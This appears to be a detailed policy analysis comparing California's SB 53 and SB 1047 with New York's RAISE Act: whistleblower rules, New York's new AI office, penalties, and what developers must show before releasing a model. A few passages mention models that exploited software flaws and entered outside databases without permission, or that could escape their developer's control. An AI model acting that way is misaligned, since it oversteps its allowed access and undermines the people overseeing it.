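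The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's publishing and reporting rules or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The second ground covers danger from any foundation model, including one below the compute threshold, and doesn't require the company to have broken any law.

If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can order temporary relief during the case and award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins.

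Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month. At least every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the internal channel and the rule that companies must tell staff their rights, but judged the protections inadequate overall. LawAI notes that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel but reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation, so someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could lose their anonymity and have no claim under the new rules.

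Employees outside the covered group still have some protection under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government or to a suitable person in the company. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, an engineer or a salesperson can now report such a breach with legal protection. This closes a gap that the working group had identified, at least for large developers. Ordinary employees don't get the same protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

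### Did the late amendments narrow the protection too far?

The July version protected all employees and contractors, and it barred developers from silencing outside firms that assessed catastrophic risk for them. Between 2 and 5 September, legislators narrowed the protections to covered employees. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, had supported an early draft and told the San Francisco Public Press that they regretted the change.

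SB 53's whistleblower protections apply before or after harm occurs, as Wiener told the newspaper. A covered employee can warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt and needs only reasonable cause to believe in it. The newspaper's investigation was wrong to report that employees are protected only if someone has already been hurt or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. It took this from the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm, but the whistleblower rules use that definition to determine which employees are covered, not to limit what they can report.

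But the critics are right that the threshold is high. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a flaw could cause. LawAI points out that an employee who expects 49 deaths can't rely on the catastrophic risk provision, and one who expects several hundred might not be able to either if the deaths would come from separate incidents. Its analysts worry that employees will stay silent because they can't tell whether a risk meets the threshold. They contrast this with New York's existing whistleblower law, which protects reports of serious danger to even one person.

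It is also unclear which employees SB 53 protects. LawAI suggests that a court might include anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, or only the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. An employee who wrongly assumed they were covered and reported a danger that broke no law could lose their job without a claim under SB 53.

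Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about employees revealing trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would lead some to use the law unfairly. But SB 53 protects reports to officials and people inside the company, not to the press, and whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests. Protecting more people would therefore have put few secrets at risk.

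Some explanations of the law miss its exclusion of contractors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists them among the people protected. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as employees. A tester on a three-week contract probably couldn't make that case.

A company that punishes a whistleblower risks a lawsuit, but the state can fine it at most $10,000 per violation. When an employee makes a protected report to the attorney general about a model that is dangerous but breaks no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in, according to LawAI.

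## How does New York's RAISE Act differ from SB 53?

The RAISE Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is mostly SB 53 with a stronger regulator. It copies California's definitions, its transparency reports and nearly all of its framework rules. It sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers. The office can add reporting rules, register the largest developers and charge them for its costs. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047, because it banned developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it only after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace it.

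### The bill of June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, six months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared the bill's rules to seatbelts and airbags.

The bill covered companies based on their spending rather than their revenue. A company became a "large developer" once it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. An investor-funded laboratory that met this threshold would have had every duty in the bill even if it had no product, while companies below the threshold would have had none.

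The New York bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. For autonomous conduct, SB 53 covers only cyberattacks and four named crimes, while the New York bill covered any offence in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Casualties under the New York bill did not have to come from a single incident.

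The definition was narrower when a human user caused the harm. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the developer could reasonably have prevented it, and the user's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. A developer whose model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a terrorist could have argued that an attack was possible but not probable.

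Before deploying a model, a large developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm and theft, name the senior staff responsible, and describe the testing in detail. The testing had to cover whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power, combine it with other software or use it to build another frontier model. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website would have required a protocol specific enough for a third party to check easily whether the developer had followed it, but legislators dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

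### The ban on unreasonable risk

The strictest rule in the bill text published by the New York State Senate was that a large developer "shall not deploy" a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate clause required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place to prevent such a risk.

Under the bill, deploying a model included using it inside the company, except to train or develop the model, to evaluate it or other frontier models, or to comply with the law. A company that kept a dangerous model off the market but used it to run its own security would have had to meet the test. On a literal reading, so would a company that used one model to build the next, because the exception for development covered only work on the model itself.

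This rule closely resembled the ban in the final SB 1047, but it would have let the attorney general seek a fine or a court order before anyone was hurt. SB 1047 reserved fines for cases of actual harm, theft or an imminent threat.

New York's bill had few of the safeguards that SB 1047 attached to its ban. It did not require an auditor, a signed statement from an executive or a means of shutting a model down, and its duties applied before deployment instead of before training. Developers had to keep their test results but did not have to send them to the state, so a company that misjudged a model could have released it without any official seeing the results.

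The bill also left "unreasonable risk" undefined and gave courts no factors to weigh, whereas SB 1047 had listed factors for judging reasonable care. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide what "unreasonable risk" meant. That was a little overstated, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. Still, a company planning a release would have had no official guidance on how much risk was too much.

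### Hochul's condition

The legislature did not enrol the bill until 9 December 2025, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* (2025). By then SB 53 had been California law for more than two months, so Hochul had a finished text to work from.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

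In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office called the law a "new floor for AI safety", won despite millions of dollars of lobbying by big technology companies. The announcement said the law required safety and security protocols, a term the replacement does not use. Gounardes introduced that replacement, S8828, on 8 January. The Assembly passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). By then the ban on unreasonable risk had apparently been in force for eight days.

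Hochul's complaint was fair about the ban but weaker against the rest of the bill, since a duty to keep repeatable test records is fairly specific. Legislators could have answered her complaint by defining unreasonable risk or borrowing SB 1047's list of factors, but they deleted the ban instead.

### What the rewrite removed and added

The amendment, published by the New York State Senate (2026), removed four duties:

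- not to deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- to put appropriate safeguards in place against such a risk;
- to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- to give the attorney general, on request, a safety plan with only the redactions that federal law requires.

The new text also leaves out the attorney general's express power to seek a court order and cuts the maximum fines by 90%. Large developers must still apply the safeguards they commit to in their own frameworks.

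The rewrite made the law stricter in some ways. The final Act requires a report on each new model and regular summaries of the risks from internal use, neither of which the 2025 bill required. Smaller frontier developers now have some duties. A risk now counts as catastrophic above 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100. The 2025 bill banned only knowingly false statements in or about the documents a developer produced under the law, and the final Act replaced that rule with SB 53's broader ban on misleading statements.

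But changing the test from spending to revenue gave the RAISE Act the same gap as SB 53. A laboratory that has spent billions of investors' dollars on training but sells nothing no longer counts as a large developer, so it has only the lighter duties of a smaller one.

### Where New York still goes further than California

The RAISE Act and SB 53 require frameworks that cover the same ten subjects, but in different words. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* states that the two laws require identical frameworks, but a company that promises only to test its models "as appropriate" would have a harder time defending that phrase in New York. Most companies will probably publish one framework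 for both states, so New York's wording could improve what Californians read.

New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The other main differences are in the regulator's information and powers.

| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE Act from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
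| Passing those summaries to other agencies | No express power | The office can share them, and must consider sending them to the attorney general |
| Public list of large developers | None | The office publishes one |
| Ownership of developers | No disclosure | Large developers disclose major owners to the office |
| Cost of oversight | The state pays | Large developers pay |
| New reporting duties | The legislature must pass a law | The office can adopt rules |
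| Whistleblowers | Special rules for some employees | No special rules; general state law applies |

The legal basis for the register is section 1428 of the General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially.

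This differs from a licence because the Act gives the office no grounds for refusing a company because of how dangerous its model is. Any company can keep operating if it files and pays. The penalty for failing to do so is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed, which amounts to $365,000 a year before fees for a business with revenue above $500 million. The register's main value is that it will show the public which companies consider themselves large frontier developers.

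Privately held developers must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, and everyone who did in the previous five years. Publicly traded developers must name only owners of 50% or more, so a company will have to disclose much less once it goes public. The information could help the state find out whether a foreign government or a rival has a stake in a private laboratory, but not how the laboratory's models behave.

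The fee resembles one proposed in SB 1047 that Ball called an implicit tax. New York's law divides the office's costs "pro rata" among large developers but sets neither a formula nor a cap. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The fee also makes the office's budget less dependent on the legislature's willingness to fund it.

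The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It presumably covers a chatbot with customers in Brooklyn. It does not cover a model that a Californian company trains and uses only outside New York, so New York's summaries of internal use could miss some of the most capable unreleased models.

### What rulemaking could add

California's agencies can't create new reporting duties for developers. If officials find that the reports contain too little information, they have to persuade the legislature to pass another bill.

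New York's office can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the Act. If it decides that more information would help safety and transparency, it may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. The Act's examples include information gathered after a critical safety incident and delivering frameworks to the office.

If a company loses control of a model and someone is hurt, the Act requires a first report with the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The office could also require the company to explain, a month later, what caused the incident, which safeguards failed and what it has changed. If the office published a version of that second report, engineers at other companies could learn much more from it than from the first.

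A rule could also define "in detail", for example by requiring a framework to state the test results at which a company would hold back a model. More ambitiously, the office could require developers to publish their reasons for releasing a model despite a worrying test, a duty similar to one California's legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025. This would bring New York closer to requiring a safety case, though no official would have to accept the developer's argument before release.

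The power concerns information, so a rule that capped risk or banned a release would probably exceed it. A developer could argue that permission to "consider" new reporting requirements is not permission to impose them, although the general power to adopt rules weakens that argument. In September 2026 Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The office could plausibly require companies to disclose whether they have one, but requiring them to build one would probably take a new law.

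The office's rules are probably also enforceable. The attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a document required under the article, which presumably includes documents required by the rules.

The choice of department also matters. The law firm Jones Walker contrasts California's emergency agency with DFS, which has a reputation for aggressively enforcing cybersecurity rules. According to Alston & Bird, the Act gives DFS direct authority over large AI developers, not just financial firms. In GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, Kaitlin Asrow, then the department's acting superintendent, presented the office as an extension of the department's experience balancing innovation with safeguards. That experience should help with registration, confidential filings and enforcement, but less with judging whether a company properly tested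 a model for biological risks. The office will need to hire people with that expertise.

DFS may also be well placed to share confidential safety reports with other states. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending them through an existing platform for financial regulators. The Act already lets the office pass reports to other government bodies, so a state without a frontier AI law could benefit from New York's law.

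### The office prepares to open

The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He became deputy director and will oversee the Act's introduction.

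DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and was still hiring staff. James had also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, which partly makes up for the Act's lack of whistleblower rules.

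On the day the registration portal opened, Hochul launched a separate research centre to test frontier systems. It will bring more than 80 researchers to Binghamton University, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*, and will evaluate safety frameworks as well as models. The RAISE Act does not give the centre the right to examine unreleased models, so its access will depend on the companies unless the law changes.

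DIGIT's first annual report is not due until 2028. It must include anonymised information about incidents and any changes to the Act that the office recommends.

### Was the rewrite a good bargain?

Hochul said the law built on California's framework to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that critics of the 2025 bill had warned it could slow innovation and fracture national policy. The text that New York's law shares with California's addresses much of the second complaint.

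Lawyers who advise companies were fairly positive. One said in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the statute does a "pretty good job" of balancing innovation and consumer protection. Danny Tobey, a partner at DLA Piper, thought the two states' laws might become a de facto federal standard. A White House official, responding to Hochul in September, still complained of a "patchwork of conflicting state laws". That phrase describes these two laws poorly, because a company can comply with both by writing its framework to New York's wording, keeping California's whistleblower rules and meeting the shorter deadlines.

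New York got this consistency by dropping the only rule in either state that would have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. How much it gave up depends on whether the attorney general could have enforced the ban. Her office would have struggled to act in time except in obvious cases, because it would not have had routine access to test results and the ban did not define unreasonable risk. The final Act is easier to enforce, but it holds companies only to their own promises.

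The Reason Foundation's worry about executive power also still applies to the rewritten law, though in a different form. The attorney general no longer decides which risks look unreasonable enough to sue over, but unelected officials at DFS can add reporting duties without a vote in the legislature. This new power is much narrower, and companies will at least be able to read the rules before they have to follow them.

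At the end of October 2026, Gounardes, the law's sponsor, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second bill that would go further, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. Gounardes argued that "we can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves". According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, which would close the gap for laboratories with no revenue. Under the bill, DIGIT could limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act had given her the power to seek such orders, but an amendment by Gounardes removed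 it seven months before he introduced the new bill.

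## What must a developer show before release under each text?

SB 1047 and the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that was too dangerous. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act allow a large developer to release a risky model if its own framework permits the release and it describes the risk honestly. A large developer violates these laws if it fails to publish or file a required document, misleads people about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical incident or departs from its framework.

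The table compares the first and last versions of California's SB 1047, New York's June 2025 RAISE bill, and the two enacted laws, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The entries for the enacted laws describe the duties of large frontier developers.

| Text | Claim required | Standard | Evidence | Who judges it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
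| SB 1047 as introduced (February 2024) | The model has no hazardous capability and isn't close to one; failing that, safeguards leave no unreasonable risk | "Reasonably exclude the possibility"; reasonable safeguards | Tests by experts who modify the model to bring out its abilities | The developer, which certifies its answer to a state office that can't reject it | Fines of up to 10% of development cost, or 30% for a repeat; damages; shutdown or deletion of the model |
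| SB 1047 as enrolled (August 2024) | The model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable care, plus a ban on release at unreasonable risk | Repeatable test records, a published protocol, a signed statement, a yearly audit | The developer, later an auditor, and a court if the attorney general sues | Court orders and damages; fines of up to 10% or 30% of computing cost, but only after harm or an imminent threat |
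| RAISE as passed (June 2025) | Deployment creates no unreasonable risk of critical harm | Unreasonable risk, which the bill doesn't define | Repeatable test records and a published protocol | The developer, and a court if the attorney general sues | Fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat; court orders |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | None about safety; a summary of risk assessments and their results | The developer's own framework; no misleading statements | Whatever tests the framework calls for | The developer; a court can decide only whether it kept its promises and told the truth | Nothing for misjudging the danger; up to $1 million for each broken promise, false statement or missing report |
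| RAISE as amended (March 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same, but the framework must explain "in detail" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same, with up to $3 million for a repeat |

Under all five texts, the developer makes the first judgment, and no public official has to approve the model before its public release. The texts differ most when the evidence is unclear.

### A finished model with ambiguous biology tests

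Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has just finished training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Development cost $200 million excluding salaries, of which $150 million went to computing power. These figures put the company in the top tier under every text. Because the model outperforms all its rivals, SB 1047 as introduced would have required the company to follow the bill's precautions during training.

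The company runs two biology tests. In one, 40 volunteers with no laboratory training plan an eight-step procedure that stands in for making a weapon. The 20 who use the model get five steps right on average, and the 20 who use a search engine get four. With so few volunteers, the gap could be due to chance. In the other test, outside biologists spend three weeks with a version of the model that never refuses. It corrects their deliberate mistakes in most steps but keeps failing at one they consider essential, and they can't tell whether more fine-tuning would fix that. When the company switches its filters back on, the biologists get a useful answer in one attempt out of 50.

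Under SB 1047 as introduced, the company can't certify this model, because a model that fails only one step out of eight is too close to a hazardous capability. The filters don't help at this stage, since outsiders might remove them. The company may keep testing. If the biologists spend another two months fine-tuning the model for the missing step and it still fails, the company can try again to make the determination.

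In the meantime, the company may sell access through its own servers, as long as it has reasonable safeguards and no unreasonable risk remains. If a filter fails once in 50 attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one useful answer (1 − 0.98^50). To defend the release, the company would need to spot people who keep trying and close their accounts, and it could not sensibly publish the weights.

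The enrolled SB 1047 lets the company take its safeguards into account from the start. The company must record its tests and take reasonable care over those safeguards. It may then release the model through its servers if a careful developer would have done so on the same evidence. In a lawsuit by the attorney general, three weeks of expert testing would look inadequate if other leading developers allowed three months. If the risk is unreasonable, the company may not release the model or use it for its own research. It must also send the attorney general a signed statement within 30 days of release.

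The company would reach much the same result under the June 2025 RAISE bill, with less paperwork. But the attorney general could sue the day after release, even if nobody had been hurt, and ask a court to stop the deployment. The company would probably rely on the bill's test for harm by human users and argue that a terrorist's misuse was not a "probable consequence" of selling a chatbot.

Under SB 53, the company applies its own framework. Suppose the framework promises extra safeguards for any model that gives novices "significant" help, and leaves managers to decide whether a model meets that standard. A one-step gap that might be due to chance does not clearly show significant help, so the managers may decide that the model falls below the threshold. The company may then release the model, or even publish its weights, and the law does not require it to run a larger trial first.

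SB 53 does control how the company describes the tests. By the day of release, the company must publish a summary of both tests and their results. Suppose the summary reports that the volunteers showed "no statistically significant" benefit and leaves out the biologists. The statement about the volunteers is true, but a trial of 40 people could easily miss a moderate benefit, and a reader would conclude that the company had found nothing to worry about. The attorney general could argue that the summary was materially misleading, and the company would have to show that it was reasonable and written in good faith. The company would be much safer writing that the tests could not rule out some help to novices.

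If the company's framework instead treats an inconclusive result as crossing the threshold, the company must apply the safeguards it promised for that level. It could also weaken the framework, but it would have to publish the change within 30 days and give a reason.

From January 2027, the final RAISE Act would lead to the same outcome, with two complications. A framework that does not say how to handle unclear results would be hard to defend as detailed, because such results are common. The company must also register with the state office before it operates the model in New York.

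### If the company turns out to be wrong

Suppose a university group finds a way past the filters six months after release and gets the model to complete the missing step. The group tells the company but publishes nothing, and nobody has been hurt.

The enrolled SB 1047 banned making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk, and that wording covers a model already on sale. A company that learned of a flaw in its filters after release would have had to repair them quickly or withdraw the model. The June 2025 RAISE bill defined deployment to include making a model available, so its ban would probably have worked the same way.

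SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have no such rule. The company's transparency report is now out of date, but neither law expressly requires a correction, because the duty to publish arises with a new or substantially modified model. The discovery isn't a critical safety incident either, since nearly every category of incident requires actual harm. The company has to act only if its framework commits it to reassess models after release. But it would risk legal trouble if it repeated its old claims about the model after learning they were wrong.

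### Penalties for a model that cost $200 million

According to the California Legislature's committee analysis of the March 2024 version, SB 1047's maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for each later one. For this company, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. The enrolled bill based the penalties on the market price of the computing power instead, which lowers the maximums to $15 million and $45 million.

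| Text | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later one | When the state can seek it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | $20 million | $60 million | Any violation |
| SB 1047 as enrolled | $15 million | $45 million | Only if the violation causes harm or theft, or poses an imminent threat |
| RAISE as passed | $10 million | $30 million | Any violation of the developer's duties |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | A missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's framework |
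| RAISE as amended | $1 million | $3 million | The same four failures |

The March 2024 bill set fines as a percentage of a model's cost, so the developer of a $1 billion model could have been fined up to $100 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, whatever the model cost.

If a company skips a second round of expert testing that its framework promises, then announces that it followed the framework, it commits two violations in California, with penalties of up to $2 million in total. In New York, the penalties could reach $4 million if a court treated the false announcement as a later violation. The combined $6 million is 3% of what the model cost. Two violations of the March 2024 bill could have led to penalties of $80 million, or 40%.

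Neither current law specifies how to count violations. If a misleading report stays online for 200 days, the attorney general might treat that as one violation or argue that it is many. New York's legislators set a daily fine of $1,000 for companies that fail to register, so a court might infer that they didn't intend a daily fine for misleading reports. The office in the Department of Financial Services can impose the registration fine after a hearing, without going to court.

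If the model brings in $40 million a month, two more months of testing would postpone $80 million of revenue. A company that thought only about money would not wait two months to avoid a $1 million fine, and it might not wait to avoid a $20 million one. SB 1047's other remedies would have been stronger deterrents. The introduced bill let a court respond to harm or an imminent threat by ordering the company to delete the model, which would destroy the whole $200 million investment. The enrolled bill allowed damages, including punitive damages, and voided any contract term meant to shift the developer's liability to its customers.

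The enrolled version of SB 1047 would also have fined cloud providers that failed to check who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model, by up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related ones. Auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke its audit rules would have faced the same penalties. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act put no duties on cloud providers or auditors.

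### What the disclosure laws leave out

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act let developers choose their own capability thresholds and do not require them to keep the remaining risk below any set level. Two companies could therefore run the same tests on equally capable models and lawfully make opposite decisions about release.

The laws also don't require developers to argue that the risk is acceptable. The hypothetical company must summarise its two biology tests, but it doesn't have to explain why one useful answer in 50 attempts is acceptable, or say whether it considered people who would try more than once. A safety case would have to address both points.

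No official approves the release, and New York's registration requirement gives its office no say over a model's safety.

Both laws provide only for fines, and neither gives the attorney general an express power to halt a release. California's attorney general might still ask a court for an order under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, and New York's has a similar power against repeated illegal acts. Such an order could make a company follow its framework or correct a false report, but it would not stop a dangerous release that the framework allowed and the company described accurately.

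### What the disclosure laws add

Before these laws, a company could drop a voluntary safety commitment and usually face nothing worse than bad publicity. Now the state can sue a large developer that breaks its published framework. A precise commitment, such as giving outside biologists at least eight weeks with every new model, protects the public even if a new chief executive sees no value in it.

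The state can enforce the ban on misleading statements without proving that anyone relied on the statement or suffered harm. In the biology example, the company's lawyers would probably worry most about this rule, because a press office would want to simplify test results like these.

The published documents could also serve as evidence in court. Victims of an attack who sued the developer for negligence could use its transparency report to show that it knew the tests were unclear, and its rivals' frameworks to show what other developers did in the same position. California's Evidence Code might also help them, because it lets a court presume negligence if a defendant broke a statute designed to prevent the kind of injury that followed. If the developer had broken its own framework, it would have violated SB 53, and the victims could argue that the presumption applies. The developer would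 answer that SB 53 is a disclosure law. But the legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which supports the victims.

The same possibility gives a company a reason to publish as little as it can. Victims could use a frank report of ambiguous results as evidence in a lawsuit, while a short, accurate one would give them less to quote.

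The main benefit for legislators is that they can compare companies' reports. One unclear biology test result may reflect a poor experiment, but if five companies report the same kind of unclear result, then probably either the test needs replacing or the models are approaching a level that deserves a stricter rule. California's legislators had no common set of reports to consult when they debated SB 1047 in 2024.

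### Is disclosure enough?

The case for starting with disclosure is that no one could confidently write much else into law. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. SB 1047's history supports him, since the bill's central test went through three standards in seven months. The biology example does too, because a ban on unreasonable risk would require a judge to settle a question that specialists had failed to settle with access to the model.

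Ziosi and colleagues make a similar argument from uncertainty in a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, but they are more open about the law's limits. They write that hypothetical dangers became real in the year after SB 53 passed, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be "the final chapter", and they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

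Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law, and the report lists these moves. Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, is now at Anthropic. Ball, who attacked SB 1047 in 2024 and served on the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI, and another contributor works for the California emergency office that receives the incident reports. The report's praise for trusting companies' expertise comes partly from people who now work for them, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

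The sharpest criticism comes from Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, which concludes that SB 53 does not deal adequately with catastrophic risk because it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The analysis rates the law against ten principles on a four-level scale, and the law scores no higher than "partial" on any of them. Safety, accountability and governance rate only "vague", because SB 53 does not ban dangerous releases, require audits or create a dedicated regulator. The analysis adds that SB 1047 would have scored higher on all three.

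The word "intentions" is unfair to SB 53, because developers must also report the results of their assessments and can be fined for not doing what they said they would. Some of the low scores also have little to do with catastrophes. The two zeros are for explainability and for the handling of training data, including intellectual property, and better copyright rules would not make a model less useful to a terrorist. The low safety rating is much harder to dismiss, because the company in the biology example could fully comply with SB 53 and still publish the weights of a model that might be one step short of helping to make a weapon.

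Disclosure prevents harm only if someone who reads the report can act on it in time. It works fairly well when a product fails its own buyers, because they can switch to another. But the people most at risk from a biological attack may never have heard of the model, and a customer boycott would come too late if the company had already published the weights.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that reports on current models will improve the rules for later ones. This argument is strong if dangerous abilities arrive gradually and early incidents are small. It is weaker if the first serious incident is a catastrophe, because the evidence would come only after great harm. Much of the disagreement is about which of these is more likely, and the disclosures are one of the few ways to find out.

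Disclosure laws also give companies less reason to resolve an ambiguous result. Under SB 1047 as introduced, the hypothetical company would have had to keep its precautions in place until it could rule out the danger, whereas SB 53 lets it leave the question open. A larger trial would cost money, postpone the release, and might produce a clear finding that triggers expensive safeguards. Unless its framework requires the trial, the company is better off in the short term not running it.

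Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants to put this burden back on developers. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), he calls for compulsory federal vetting to determine whether a frontier model is safe to release. He notes that the country has long regulated products that affect health and safety, and argues that although the worst harms were still theoretical in August 2026, models already had abilities that could cause them, especially in hacking. A vetting agency would have faced the same unclear biology results as the company, but it could have insisted on a larger trial, or allowed access through the company's servers and refused permission to publish the weights. It would also have to compete with the laboratories for scientists, and it would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

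Other critics want more than disclosure but less than a licence. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants AI companies' decisions to serve the public interest. SB 53 goes beyond pure self-regulation because the state can enforce a company's framework, but the company still writes it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would eventually let approved private firms assess models, provided the government always keeps the power to act when those firms fail. Illinois has added outside audits to its law, but these check whether a company follows its framework and don't give anyone the power to stop a release.

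The rules that might have provided such a power also had defenders. LawAI published a commentary on the RAISE bill's original duty to prevent unreasonable risk, in which it answered critics including Ball and warned that if such laws failed, the likely result was worse law or none. New York's experience partly bears out that warning, because Hochul's objections led to a law with better reporting but no ban, which is worse for anyone mainly concerned about a reckless release.

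Some critics think even disclosure goes too far. *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, from the free-market R Street Institute, warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose heavy compliance costs. SB 53 lets companies redact both kinds of information, so the worry about exposure is weak. The compliance costs are harder to judge but are probably small for a company that spends $200 million on one model and already publishes a system card. The industry's complaint is stronger when it concerns differences between jurisdictions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus, though governments still disagree about definitions and scope.

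Bronwyn Howell, also of the American Enterprise Institute, argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to manage that risk alone. In the biology example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders, which would protect people whichever model an attacker used. But screening would do nothing about a model that launches cyberattacks by itself or escapes its developer's control.

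## What have developers published under SB 53?

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document to serve as its legal framework under SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Each kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document that it can change more freely. Companies mostly publish their transparency reports inside the system cards they were already issuing with new models. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk assessments have mostly agreed that the risk was low but have been much less sure that Anthropic's evidence showed this.

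### New documents alongside the old ones

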